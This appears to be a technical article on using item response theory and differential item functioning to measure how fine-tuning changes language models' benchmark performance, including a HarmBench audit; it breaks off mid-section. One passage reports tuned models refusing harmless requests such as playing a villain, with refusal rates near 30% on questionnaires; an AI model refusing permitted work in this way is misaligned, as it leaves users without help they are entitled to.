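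Parameter recovery is another useful check. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) generates artificial responses from the fitted model, fits the model again, and measures how close the new estimates are to the original ones. A tuning study can also simulate an equal gain in every domain and count how often the full analysis falsely reports a domain-specific effect.

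**Held-out prediction.** The last check is whether the model predicts responses it has not seen. Land and Bikel hid 10% of the cells, refitted the model and predicted the missing values. The log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the observed outcome, was 0.271, compared with 0.339 using only each item's average pass rate and 0.427 using one average for everything. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 76%, 71% and 65% for the true outcome. IRT predicts better than the item averages, though much of the predictive power comes from just knowing which items are hard.

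### Many items and few language models

School tests often have thousands of pupils and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks usually have many items and few language models, which causes most of the trouble in fitting IRT to them. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while the error in difficulty shrinks with the square root of the number of language models. A long benchmark can therefore measure a language model's ability well even if the difficulty of each item remains uncertain.

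Under the Rasch model, if the abilities are known exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty is 1/√(N · P(1 − P)) when N language models each pass it with probability P.

| Language models | Standard error at 50% passed | At 90% passed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 logits | 0.96 logits |
| 34 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 114 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

AIMS's MT-Bench data cover 34 chat models, so even in this best case a single item's 95% interval is about ±0.7 logits. Errors partly cancel in the average over a category. But estimating a separate discrimination (a) for each item makes its difficulty (b) less certain, especially when a is close to zero, because the program divides by a to obtain b. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero, which leaves their difficulty undefined. The analysis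 included more than 6,500 language models, so a large sample does not guarantee that every item is informative.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of these problems. They simulated responses under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so that they could compare the estimates with the true values, which are unknown in real data. They tried three IRT models and four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference (a faster approximation to MCMC) and a neural network.

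The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed. A tuning study is likely to meet both conditions, since it may include only a handful of model families, with the untuned models clustered at one level of ability and the tuned models at another. Simulating data with the same number of models and spread of abilities is therefore more informative than relying on a general minimum sample size.

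Pass-or-fail scoring treats a language model that gives the right option on a multiple-choice item a probability of 0.51 the same as one that gives it 0.99. To get more information from each language model, Takayama and Shimizu propose fitting the 2PL model to the probability itself where it is available, and to the pass or fail where it is not. In a simulation that began with 100 language models scored as pass or fail, adding 50 with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 scored as pass or fail. The advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level rather than measuring it.

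Adding models with pass/fail scores to a sample with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise observations equal weight. In real MMLU data, 22 language models had both kinds of record, and their ability estimates tended to be higher from the pass/fail records. Using probabilities for the untuned model and pass/fail scores for the tuned one could therefore make tuning appear to improve ability when it hadn't. Even with probabilities for both, tuning might make a model more confident without changing its answers, and the method would treat that as a change in ability.

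Open-ended questions have no fixed options for a model to assign probabilities to, and the probability of the right option is unavailable for some reasoning models because they think before answering. In both cases, an analyst has only passes and fails. The closest substitute for a probability is the pass rate over several answers to the same item, such as 7 out of 10. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated answers reduce noise but do not add independent language models.

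For a matched pair, the Rasch model offers a way around the problem. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the untuned and tuned models pass a given item. The ratio of the chance that only the tuned model passes to the chance that only the untuned model passes is

p₂(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂)] = e^(θ₂ − θ₁)

The difficulty b cancels, so the analyst can estimate the gain in a category without estimating any difficulties. If only the tuned model passes 20 mathematics items and only the untuned model passes 8, the estimated gain is log(20/8) = 0.92 logits, with a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/8) = 0.42. Items that both models pass or both fail do not affect the estimate. Any difficulty peculiar to this model family also cancels, as long as it is the same before and after tuning. This method requires independent answers, equal discrimination and no guessing. Ten items per category will rarely provide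 enough disagreements to use it.

### Saturated and faulty items

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit d on the success rate of even the strongest language model:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Saturation was widespread. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the estimated abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3.0. GSM8K and the school science test ARC-C left especially little room for improvement. A tuning study that used such items would tend to show almost no gain, whatever effect the tuning had.

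But the study included only 12 language models, so it estimated four parameters for each item from 12 answers. When Zhou and colleagues refit the model on random subsets of the items, the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals. The same 12 language models answered every subset, so this does not show that a different 12 would give similar results. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that Zhou and colleagues' neural network provides only point estimates, and adds a measure of uncertainty.

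With only 12 language models, the upper limit d is hard to distinguish from difficulty. If nearly all the models fail an item, either a high b or a low d could explain the result. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, two science tests, ranked first and third for difficulty and had the lowest average values of d. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low values to flawed or vague questions, but the questions may have been too hard for these models. The same ambiguity could also have caused the highest difficulties to be underestimated. The evidence of saturation is stronger for the easy benchmarks, where high pass rates are visible without IRT.

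The study also shows that an item can have high discrimination and still not help to compare strong models. When Zhou and colleagues selected the 400 most discriminating items, the items separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models all had the same score. Selecting 1,000 items by information instead gave a ranking of the strong models that had a correlation of 0.90 with human preferences, compared with 0.24 for all the items. However, they used the same few models to choose the items and to test them. For a tuning study, the useful items are those whose difficulty is close to the ability of the checkpoints.

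Land and Bikel searched for faulty items with a much larger panel of 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. A better fit at 0 means that stronger models are less likely to choose the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, against 3% of the unflagged items. It compared other models' arguments for each answer, so its verdicts are not independent of the answers strong models tend to favour. Land and Bikel also reviewed the top flagged items by hand and confirmed many of the errors.

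The analysis identified mislabelled items more accurately when it used more language models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% of those with a definite verdict were mislabelled when the analysis used all 114 models. This share fell to 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

Faulty items affect estimates of domain effects because they are unevenly spread across domains. The method flagged fewer than 1% of the multiple-choice items based on GSM8K, 13% of the chat comparisons that RewardBench drew from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and 32% of the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench. RewardBench and RM-Bench test whether a model can pick the better of two answers. If a third of the labels in such a category were reversed, a model whose chance of picking the better answer rose from 50% to 73% on every item would appear to improve by only about 8 points. Chat would then seem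 to benefit much less than mathematics from the same improvement.

Some flagged items may be sound, so an analyst should not delete them all without checking. Land and Bikel's method flagged six GPQA Diamond items that they assumed were correct because experts had written and checked them. Weak models seemed to guess almost at random on these items, while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong answer. In a tuning study, the tuned models may also fail an item because tuning made them worse at it, which is the effect the study is meant to detect. It is safer to look for faulty items using other language models, then have a person check the answer key for each flagged item without knowing how the tuned models scored.

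## Testing whether tuning changes how single items behave

The item response models described so far give each item one difficulty for every language model. That assumption fails if tuning makes a particular question easier or harder than the models' overall gain would predict. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check the assumption one item at a time. An item has no DIF if, at every level of ability θ,

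P(pass | θ, tuned) = P(pass | θ, untuned)

*Position* calls the general form of this condition measurement invariance and argues that evaluators cannot assume it holds between models fine-tuned on different data.

### Two items with misleading pass rates

Suppose 60 tuned and 60 untuned models take the same test, and the analyst sorts all 120 into three ability bands by total score. The tuned models are stronger overall, so 30 of them are in the top band and 10 in the bottom, while 10 untuned models are in the top band and 30 in the bottom. The table shows invented passes and fails on two items.

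| Ability band | Tuned, item A | Tuned, item B | Untuned, either item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 24 |
| Middle | 10 / 10 | 6 / 14 | 10 / 10 |
| Strong | 24 / 6 | 18 / 12 | 8 / 2 |
| All | 36 / 24 (60%) | 25 / 35 (42%) | 24 / 36 (40%) |

On item A, the tuned group's overall pass rate is 20 percentage points higher, but the two groups have the same pass rate within each ability band: 20%, 50% and 80%. The tuned group leads only because more of its models are strong, so this is impact without differential item functioning (DIF).

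On item B, the two groups have almost equal raw pass rates, but the tuned models do worse in every ability band: 10% against 20%, 30% against 50%, and 60% against 80%. Given their abilities, we would expect 36 of the tuned models to pass, but only 25 did. An analyst who looked only at the raw rates would have investigated item A instead.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

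OR = Σ (tuned passes × untuned fails / N) ÷ Σ (tuned fails × untuned passes / N)

N is the number of models in a band, 40 in each. For item A both sums are 4.9, so the ratio is 1. For item B the ratio is (0.6 + 1.5 + 0.9) / (1.35 + 3.5 + 2.4) = 0.41. At the same ability, a tuned model's odds of passing item B are 0.41 times an untuned model's, a difference of −0.88 logits.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, multiplies this logarithm by 2.35 to get a score on its delta scale. Item B scores −2.1, and the negative sign means that the item is harder for the group under study. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) follows ETS guidelines and calls an effect negligible if the odds differ by a factor of less than 1.5, and large if the factor is 2 or more.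 Item B's factor is 2.4, so its effect counts as large.

Even so, the result for item B could be due to chance. If both groups had the same odds within each band, we would expect about 29 of the combined passes to come from tuned models, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The observed count of 25 gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.16 to 1.06. Zeinfeld and colleagues flag an item only if the effect is at least moderate and the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not flag item B. The item could still have DIF, because 120 models are too few to rule out a large effect.

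The matching score can include the item under test or leave it out. Leaving it out gives the "rest score", which can create false DIF on a short test. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that if the Rasch model holds and no item has DIF, models with the same total score have the same chance of passing an item, whichever group they belong to. But among models with the same rest score, those from the stronger group tend to be slightly more able, so they pass the remaining item more often.

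### When the effect depends on ability

A single odds ratio describes uniform DIF, which is the same size at every ability. Suppose an item requires a strict layout. Tuning might teach weak models to follow it while making strong models add commentary that breaks it. The odds ratio could be 3 in the weak band and a third in the strong band, and the common ratio would be close to 1. This is non-uniform DIF, and logistic regression can detect it:

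logit P(pass) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

S is the matching score, and G is 1 for tuned models and 0 for untuned ones. The analyst fits the equation with the score alone, then adds the group term, then the interaction. A better fit after adding the group term indicates uniform DIF, and a further improvement after adding the interaction indicates non-uniform DIF. Subtracting the average from S before fitting makes β₂ the group effect for a model of average ability rather than one that scored zero.

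As a minimum effect size, Zeinfeld and colleagues require that adding the two group terms raise McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035. This number is hard to interpret by itself. Predicted pass rates for tuned and untuned models at low, middle and high scores show more clearly how much the item changed and at which score levels.

A likelihood-ratio test uses an item response model instead of the observed score. Halpin, in *Part 2*, of a workshop on measurement bias, sets out the steps, which for tuned and untuned models are:

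1. Set the untuned models' abilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimate both quantities for the tuned models.
2. Fit a model in which every item has the same discrimination and difficulty in both groups.
3. Fit it again, letting the parameters of the item under test differ between groups.
4. Double the difference in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of parameters set free, which is two under the 2PL model, so the 5% cutoff is 5.99.

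Setting both means to zero in step 1 would make any overall gain look like DIF on every item.

### Cutoffs for a whole benchmark

Testing 80 items without DIF at the 5% level produces four false flags on average. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0006. An item with data as sparse as item B's would then need roughly a fivefold difference in odds to be flagged.

An analyst can instead find the cutoff by simulation:

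1. Fit an item response model in which no item has DIF.
2. Generate artificial passes and fails from it, keeping each language model's estimated ability and group label.
3. Run the full DIF analysis on the artificial data and record the largest test statistic on any item.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 simulated benchmarks to set Mantel-Haenszel cutoffs for an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench. Only one simulated benchmark in twenty contains any item above the cutoff.

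Unlike a Bonferroni correction, simulation also accounts for imperfect matching. Ability bands are broad, and the tuned models in a band may be stronger than the untuned ones. If they are 0.3 logits stronger on average, an item with no DIF will have an odds ratio of about 1.35. The simulated data contain the same mismatch, which raises the cutoff.

The simulation still treats language models as independent given their abilities. Stewart and colleagues warn that models from one developer share training pipelines, which may inflate apparent DIF. For example, if sixty tuned checkpoints come from six families, those within each family could share the same quirks. An analyst can check this by resampling whole families, keeping both checkpoints of every matched pair together, and seeing whether the item is still flagged.

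The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to limit false flags to a chosen share of all flags, such as 5%, rather than prevent them entirely. This suits a search for items worth reading, but a claim about one particular item calls for the stricter cutoff.

### Anchor items and circular reasoning

All these tests match the groups on a score or ability scale that comes from other items. Anchor items are the items that analysts assume work the same way in both groups. In the likelihood-ratio test above, every item except the one under test is an anchor.

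Wallin and Huang give an example of how a bad anchor distorts the results. Five Rasch items have DIF effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits in favour of one group. If the analyst anchors the scale on the fifth item, the estimates become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and that group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher than it is. The three items without DIF now seem biased against the group, and the item with the most DIF seems to have none. Both sets of values predict the same responses, so more data would not show which is right.

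But the differences between items do not change. The fifth item is 0.2 logits more favourable than the fourth in both versions. Under the Rasch model, a domain effect measured against the average over all domains is therefore the same whichever anchors the analyst chooses. The claim that tuning helped writing and did not affect mathematics, however, depends on the anchors, because the same data are compatible with tuning having raised general ability and hurt mathematics.

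Analysts usually find anchors by purification. They test each item against all the others, remove the flagged items from the anchor set, and test again with the remaining anchors. Halpin does this with eight questions about depression, comparing female and male respondents. For the item "feel restless and walk around", the p-value is 0.002 before purification and 0.013 after it. The threshold is 0.006 with a Bonferroni correction for eight items, so this item counts as biased with the original anchors but not with the purified set.

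Purification works if most items are free of DIF, but it can fail if DIF is common and runs in one direction. Suppose tuning makes every item one logit easier in five of MT-Bench's eight categories and leaves the other three unchanged. Matching on the whole test counts the average change, 0.625 logits, as a gain in ability. Items in the five categories then appear 0.375 logits easier than expected, and items in the other three appear 0.625 logits harder. If there is only enough data to flag the larger effects, purification removes the three unchanged categories from the anchor set, and tuning then appears to have made their items a full logit harder.

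An analyst who uses the same responses to choose anchors and test items can pick anchors that look stable only by luck. Wallin and Huang note that confidence intervals and error rates are generally wrong when they are calculated as if the analyst had known in advance that the anchors were sound.

Splitting the language models into two groups avoids this reuse. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five model families, including Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks. They divided the models by owner, so that no owner's models were in both halves. After three rounds of purification on one half, they used the selected low-DIF items to score the other half, then swapped the halves.

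This design also shows how well item-level findings replicate. Depending on the benchmark, 31.5% to 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half of the models were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. The pattern is real, but most of the top fifth in one half were not in the top fifth in the other, so a tuning study needs a second sample of models before it draws strong conclusions about a single question.

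### A worked case: translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, is one of the larger applications of DIF methods to language models, though it compares languages rather than tuned and untuned models. The researchers tested 102 instruction-tuned models on the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in eleven languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. A problem has DIF if, for example, switching to Swahili makes it harder by more than it does problems in general.

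They fitted a Rasch model separately in each language and ranked the items by difficulty. The quarter of items whose ranks varied least across languages served as anchors to put each language on the English scale. They then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item differed from its difficulty in English, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

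On MGSM, they flagged an average of 48.3% of the tested items per language, and difficulty shifted by an average of 1.14 logits in either direction. With about 100 models, estimation error alone would produce an average shift of only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits for items of moderate difficulty, so much of this shift is probably real. On Global MMLU, they flagged an average of 31.8%, but Swahili raised that average considerably. Its rate was 69%, while the other five languages ranged from 21% to 27% and averaged 24%.

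These are shares of the tested items only. MGSM had 63 anchors and 187 tested items, so 48.3% is about 90 items, or 36% of the full 250. The anchors may have DIF too, but the method assumes that they have none on average.

That assumption is open to question because the anchors are chosen using the same responses as the tests, and removing the steadiest quarter of items leaves a less stable set to test. This selection alone cannot explain the result. If no item had DIF and the standard errors were right, about 12 or 13 of the 250 items would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Even if all of them were among the 187 tested items, they would make up only 7% of that set.

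A steady rank is also weak evidence that an item's difficulty is steady. The easiest problem can become two logits easier and still rank first, while a problem in the crowded middle can move thirty places after a small change in difficulty. The anchors may therefore include too many very easy and very hard items, whose difficulties are the least certain. If a translation made most items harder by the same amount, their ranks would hardly move, and the method would count the change as lower ability in that language.

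A rough calculation shows that such an error would barely change how many items get flagged, but would change the balance between harder and easier ones. Suppose the estimated shifts on MGSM are normally distributed around zero, with a spread that matches the 1.14-logit average, and that shifts larger than one logit get flagged. If the anchors were wrong by half a logit, the share of flagged items would rise from 48% to 51%. Instead of an even split, about 36% of all tested items would appear to have shifted in one direction and 15% in the other.

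The finding that many items shift in translation is therefore fairly reliable. The same error would affect a tuning study much more, because identifying which items became easier requires the direction of each shift as well. Using half of the models to choose the anchors, or choosing them from languages other than the pair under test, would avoid most of the circularity. Repeating the analysis with a different rule, such as setting the median shift to zero, would show how much the directions depend on the anchors.

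Dhar and colleagues flagged 45% of items in STEM subjects and 24% in the humanities, yet they found that difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in the sciences. Statistical power may explain this. When about half the models pass an item, its difficulty can be estimated precisely, so a shift of a given size is easier to detect. The number of flagged items in each category is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning affected that category.

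### A study of people and chatbots

Zeinfeld and colleagues applied Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression to 931 students' answers to a 22-item chemistry test, and to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They compared the students with six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which each took both tests 20 times.

Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the chemistry items and 29 of the exam items. Logistic regression, which had an extra requirement on effect size, flagged ten of each. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 of these items, but gave the opposite direction for every one. Real disagreement would almost never be this complete, so one method's direction labels are probably reversed.

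The raw scores suggest that the error is in the Mantel-Haenszel labels. Students and chatbots did about equally well on the chemistry test overall, averaging 71% and 76%. On item 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel table lists the item as favouring chatbots. Software packages differ in which group they put in the numerator of the odds ratio. An analyst can catch reversed labels by first running an invented item whose correct result is known, such as item B.

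The team also ran a placebo test worth copying. They replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students 50 times and repeated the analysis, so any flag had to be false. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy and recommended logistic regression, but their counts do not support this very well. Mantel-Haenszel produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests on the entrance exam and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test. Both rates are about 3%, below the 5% the significance level allows. Logistic regression produced none on the exam but between 31 and 40 on the chemistry test, mostly on three items that barely correlated with the rest of the test.

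The placebo test also does not account for the main weakness of the data, which is that the 20 runs of each chatbot are repeated attempts by one system, whereas the students in a placebo group are different people. If Gemini misreads a diagram, it may do so in every run and add 20 failures to the count. The sample is therefore closer to six respondents than to 120, and the study's p-values do not reflect that.

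### Possible causes of a flag

A DIF test shows that an item behaves differently, but someone has to read the answers to find out why, and can easily invent a convincing reason afterwards. Two chemistry experts attributed the chatbots' weakness on some items to visual content, subtle wording and long calculations, but they looked only at flagged items and knew which group each one favoured. Zheng and Yang paired 250 high-DIF items with similar unflagged ones and had two language models label the content, without indicating which items were flagged. None of the ten yes-or-no features chosen in advance reliably distinguished the two sets.

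A tuned model may refuse a harmless request, such as playing a villain, and receive the lowest score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates near 30% for major models on standard psychological questionnaires written for people. Counting refusals separately shows whether the item became harder or the model stopped attempting it.

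Tuning can change which answer option a model tends to pick. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B tuned with different preference methods, CPO and RDPO. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, the CPO version got 109 right and the RDPO version got 113. But the CPO version was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the RDPO version was about 35 points better when it was C. An analyst who tested these items one at a time could find DIF on many of them and look for the cause in the questions' content. Shuffling the options, or scoring the text of each option instead of its letter, would reveal a preference for particular letters. For open-ended items, a similar check is to use a second prompt with a different layout.

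Answer length can cause differential item functioning (DIF) in either direction. If tuned models write longer answers, they may reach a token limit before their conclusion or exceed a word limit in the question, which can lower their scores. A judge biased toward long answers can instead raise their scores. Checking for cut-off answers is quick, and rescoring the item with a second judge tests for bias in the first.

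**Leaked test data.** *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that items flagged as possibly leaked into training data are generally easier and separate strong from weak models less well, though the difference in difficulty is not consistent across datasets. In a matched pair, a leak during pretraining affects both checkpoints and largely cancels out, so the analyst should search the preference data for the question and try a reworded version on both checkpoints.

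*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists incorrect answer keys as a common fault, along with faulty grading, ambiguous questions and items that test an unintended skill. A wrong key puts stronger models at a disadvantage. Matching on ability should remove most of that disadvantage, but if the ability bands are broad, the stronger group will still seem to have a special weakness on the item. The remedy is to correct the key, rescore both groups and run the test again.

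## Matching on one ability or several

The tests for differential item functioning (DIF) described so far compare tuned and untuned models that have the same score, usually on the whole benchmark. This works well if the benchmark measures one ability. If it measures several, two models with equal totals may be strong in different domains, so the results depend on which score is used for matching. A test may flag many mathematics items when models are matched on the total score but none when the same models are matched on mathematics alone.

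### How a second ability causes DIF

Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give the example of a mathematics test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders read poorly, so their wrong answers may come from weak reading or weak mathematics. If a group of fifth graders all read well enough, the same test mainly measures their mathematics. The number of abilities a test measures therefore depends on who takes it.

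On this account, DIF occurs only when an item draws on a second ability and the groups differ in that ability even when they are equal in the first. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) calls the second ability "auxiliary" if the item measures it intentionally and "nuisance" if not. For a mathematics item in a tuning study, skill at following a required layout would usually be a nuisance ability.

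Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each language model several abilities. The multidimensional 2PL model is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Each θ is one ability, each a (the discrimination) is how strongly the item depends on that ability, and d is the item's easiness. Suppose a mathematics problem has a discrimination of 1 for mathematics and 0.5 for following instructions. If tuned models are one unit better at following instructions than untuned models with the same mathematical ability, the problem will seem 0.5 logits easier for them. If the untuned models pass 50% of the time, the tuned models will pass 62% of the time, although the item's parameters are the same for both groups.

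In an exploratory model, every item may depend on every ability, and the program searches for the pattern that best fits the responses. The abilities have no names, and the analyst can rotate the axes without changing any prediction. In a confirmatory model, the analyst decides in advance which items depend on which ability, for example by assigning all writing items to one and all mathematics items to another. The program then estimates how strongly the abilities correlate.

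The formula above is compensatory, because a high value of one ability can make up for a low value of another. A non-compensatory model multiplies separate chances of success:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a model has a 90% chance of meeting one requirement and a 30% chance of meeting the other, it passes 27% of the time. Raising the 90% to 99% only brings this to 30%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used such a model to test whether uneven scores on eight types of planning task came from difficulty or from a second ability. They tested 11 language models under up to three prompting conditions. Loss on held-out responses fell from 0.357 with one ability to 0.325 with two non-compensatory abilities. Larger model size and step-by-step reasoning improved one ability and barely changed the other. Researchers studying preference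 tuning look for this kind of pattern.

The evidence for this exact structure is weaker than it looks. The compensatory two-ability model had a loss of 0.353, but it gave both abilities a discrimination of 1 on every item. Only their sum affects the predictions, so it is really a one-ability model. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary multidimensional 2PL. The reported AIC and BIC values also imply that Huang and colleagues calculated BIC with a sample size of nine. With a sample size of ten or more, BIC would have favoured one ability.

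### Checks for more than one ability

An analyst can use eigenvalues to check whether to match on one ability or several, without fitting an item response model. The analyst correlates every pair of items across the language models and separates the correlations into independent patterns. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much variation the pattern explains. The analyst then repeats the calculation on random data with the same numbers of models and items, and the same pass rates, to see how large the eigenvalues can get by chance.

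The check tends to find too many abilities. With 134 models and 5,055 items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got an upper bound of 22, which they attribute to having far fewer models than items. The random data are also a poor comparison because they contain no ability. Pass/fail items of very different difficulty can produce more than one large eigenvalue even when they all measure the same ability, since the chance of passing does not rise linearly with ability. A better comparison is data simulated from a fitted psychometric model with one ability.

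Held-out log-loss, used earlier to test predictions of hidden responses, can also be used to compare models with one, two or more abilities. An extra ability that only fits noise should not improve these predictions. The comparison is fair only if every model is properly fitted.

If two abilities in a confirmatory model correlate at nearly 1, one score ranks the language models almost as well as two. But tuning can still affect the two abilities differently. Suppose mathematics and writing each have a standard deviation of 2 logits across a varied set of language models and correlate at 0.95. The difference between a language model's two abilities then has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2 × 0.05) = 0.63 logits, about the size of the domain effect for AIME in the earlier Olmo 3 example.

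### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues audited HarmBench, the test of refusing harmful requests, with results for 81 models on 398 items, which fall into three types:

- 199 standard items ask directly for something harmful.
- 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario.
- 100 copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text.

A response passed only if both AI judges gave it a perfect score. The average pass rate was 67%. Three similar datasets averaged 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse.

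The researchers hid a fifth of the responses in each of five rounds and averaged the losses. The training losses below follow from the paper's AIC values and parameter counts.

| Model | Abilities | Held-out loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 0.466 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 0.284 | 0.243 |
| Rasch, by item type | 3 | 0.263 | 0.244 |
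| 2PL, by item type | 3 | 0.258 | 0.225 |
| 2PL, by type of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 0.218 |

The model with three abilities predicted clearly better than the model with one. The eigenvalue check also supported using more than one ability, since several eigenvalues were above the level in random data. A model with seven abilities, based on HarmBench's own content categories, predicted slightly better still but required more parameters. Stewart and colleagues therefore preferred three abilities, but they do not claim to have found the true number.

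The standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.79. The copyright ability correlated less with both, at 0.45 with standard and 0.60 with contextual. A plausible reason is that a model can reproduce a song only if it memorised the lyrics, so one that hasn't may pass a copyright item without refusing.

The team then removed the copyright items and compared models with one and two abilities on the rest. Held-out loss fell from 0.293 with one ability to 0.278 with two, and it improved in all five splits. The typical probability given to the true outcome rose from 74.6% to 75.7%. Most of the evidence for separate abilities therefore comes from the copyright items.

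### A failed fit

The one-ability 2PL did much worse than the Rasch model. This is surprising because the 2PL could have matched the Rasch model's fit to the training data if every item had the same discrimination.

Overfitting can make a more flexible model predict worse. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that the 2PL and 3PL did not beat the Rasch model on held-out responses, probably because there were too few language models. But an overfitted model has a low training loss, and in the HarmBench audit the 2PL had a high loss on both training and held-out responses, so the program almost certainly failed to find a good fit. Priors may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

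The audit used py-irt, which Qu and colleagues found substantially less accurate than other packages in simulations. The audit's exploratory fits were also inaccurate. The exploratory model with three abilities fitted the training data worse than the model by item type, even though it includes that model as a special case. Held-out loss stayed between 0.282 and 0.287 for exploratory models with two to ten abilities. Because at least some of these models were poorly fitted, the similar losses do not show that two abilities are enough.

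Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same warning sign. On several benchmarks, their four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contains. An analyst should therefore compare the training fit of such nested models before looking at held-out results. If the larger model fits the training data worse, the remedy is different software, different starting values or stronger priors.

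The drop in loss from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the benefit of extra abilities. The two Rasch models give a fairer comparison because both have one parameter per item. Their loss was 0.330 with one ability and 0.263 with several, so the typical probability of the true outcome rose from 72% to 77%. This is still good evidence that HarmBench measures more than one ability. The smaller difference without copyright items is less certain because the one-ability model in that comparison was again a 2PL.

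### DIF flags that disappear

Stewart and colleagues next used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, and 48 closed models with 33 open ones. They matched the models first on one overall ability and then on a separate ability for each item type. The strict cutoff limits the chance of any false flag in a set of items to 5%. The item-by-item cutoff allows false flags on 5% of items, or about 20 of 398.

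| Comparison and matching | Flags, strict cutoff | Flags, item-by-item cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, overall | 13 | 94 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, within item type | 1 | 50 |
| Closed and open, overall | 0 | 41 |
| Closed and open, within item type | 0 | 37 |

The size of a gap in total scores is a poor guide to whether individual items have DIF. The closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and the open models 50.7%, a large impact of 1.2 logits, but there was little sign of DIF, as no item exceeded the strict cutoff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost equal averages, 86.6% and 88.9%, but 13 items functioned differently between them.

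Matching within item type removed 12 of the 13 strict flags. With logistic regression, the count fell from 17 to 2. But 50 items still exceeded the looser cutoff, two and a half times the number expected by chance. Some differences between individual items may therefore remain, although similarities among models from the same developer can inflate these counts.

One explanation is that the overall score mixes several abilities. Two models with the same total could be good at different item types, so they would differ on single items even if each ability worked the same way for both developers' models. Poor matching may also have contributed to the 13 flags, because the overall abilities probably came from the failed fit of the 2PL, the paper's main response model.

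The other explanation is that matching within item type hid a real difference between the developers. The ability estimate for copyright items comes from those same items, so if one developer's models do better on all of them, the program counts the whole difference as higher copyright ability. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not treat the absence of flags as evidence that the developers are alike.

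### How matching absorbs a domain effect

Suppose tuning makes every mathematics item one logit harder and leaves every other domain unchanged. The table shows results for a model with a mathematical ability of 1 on three Rasch items. The last column shows a different, untuned model with an ability of 0.

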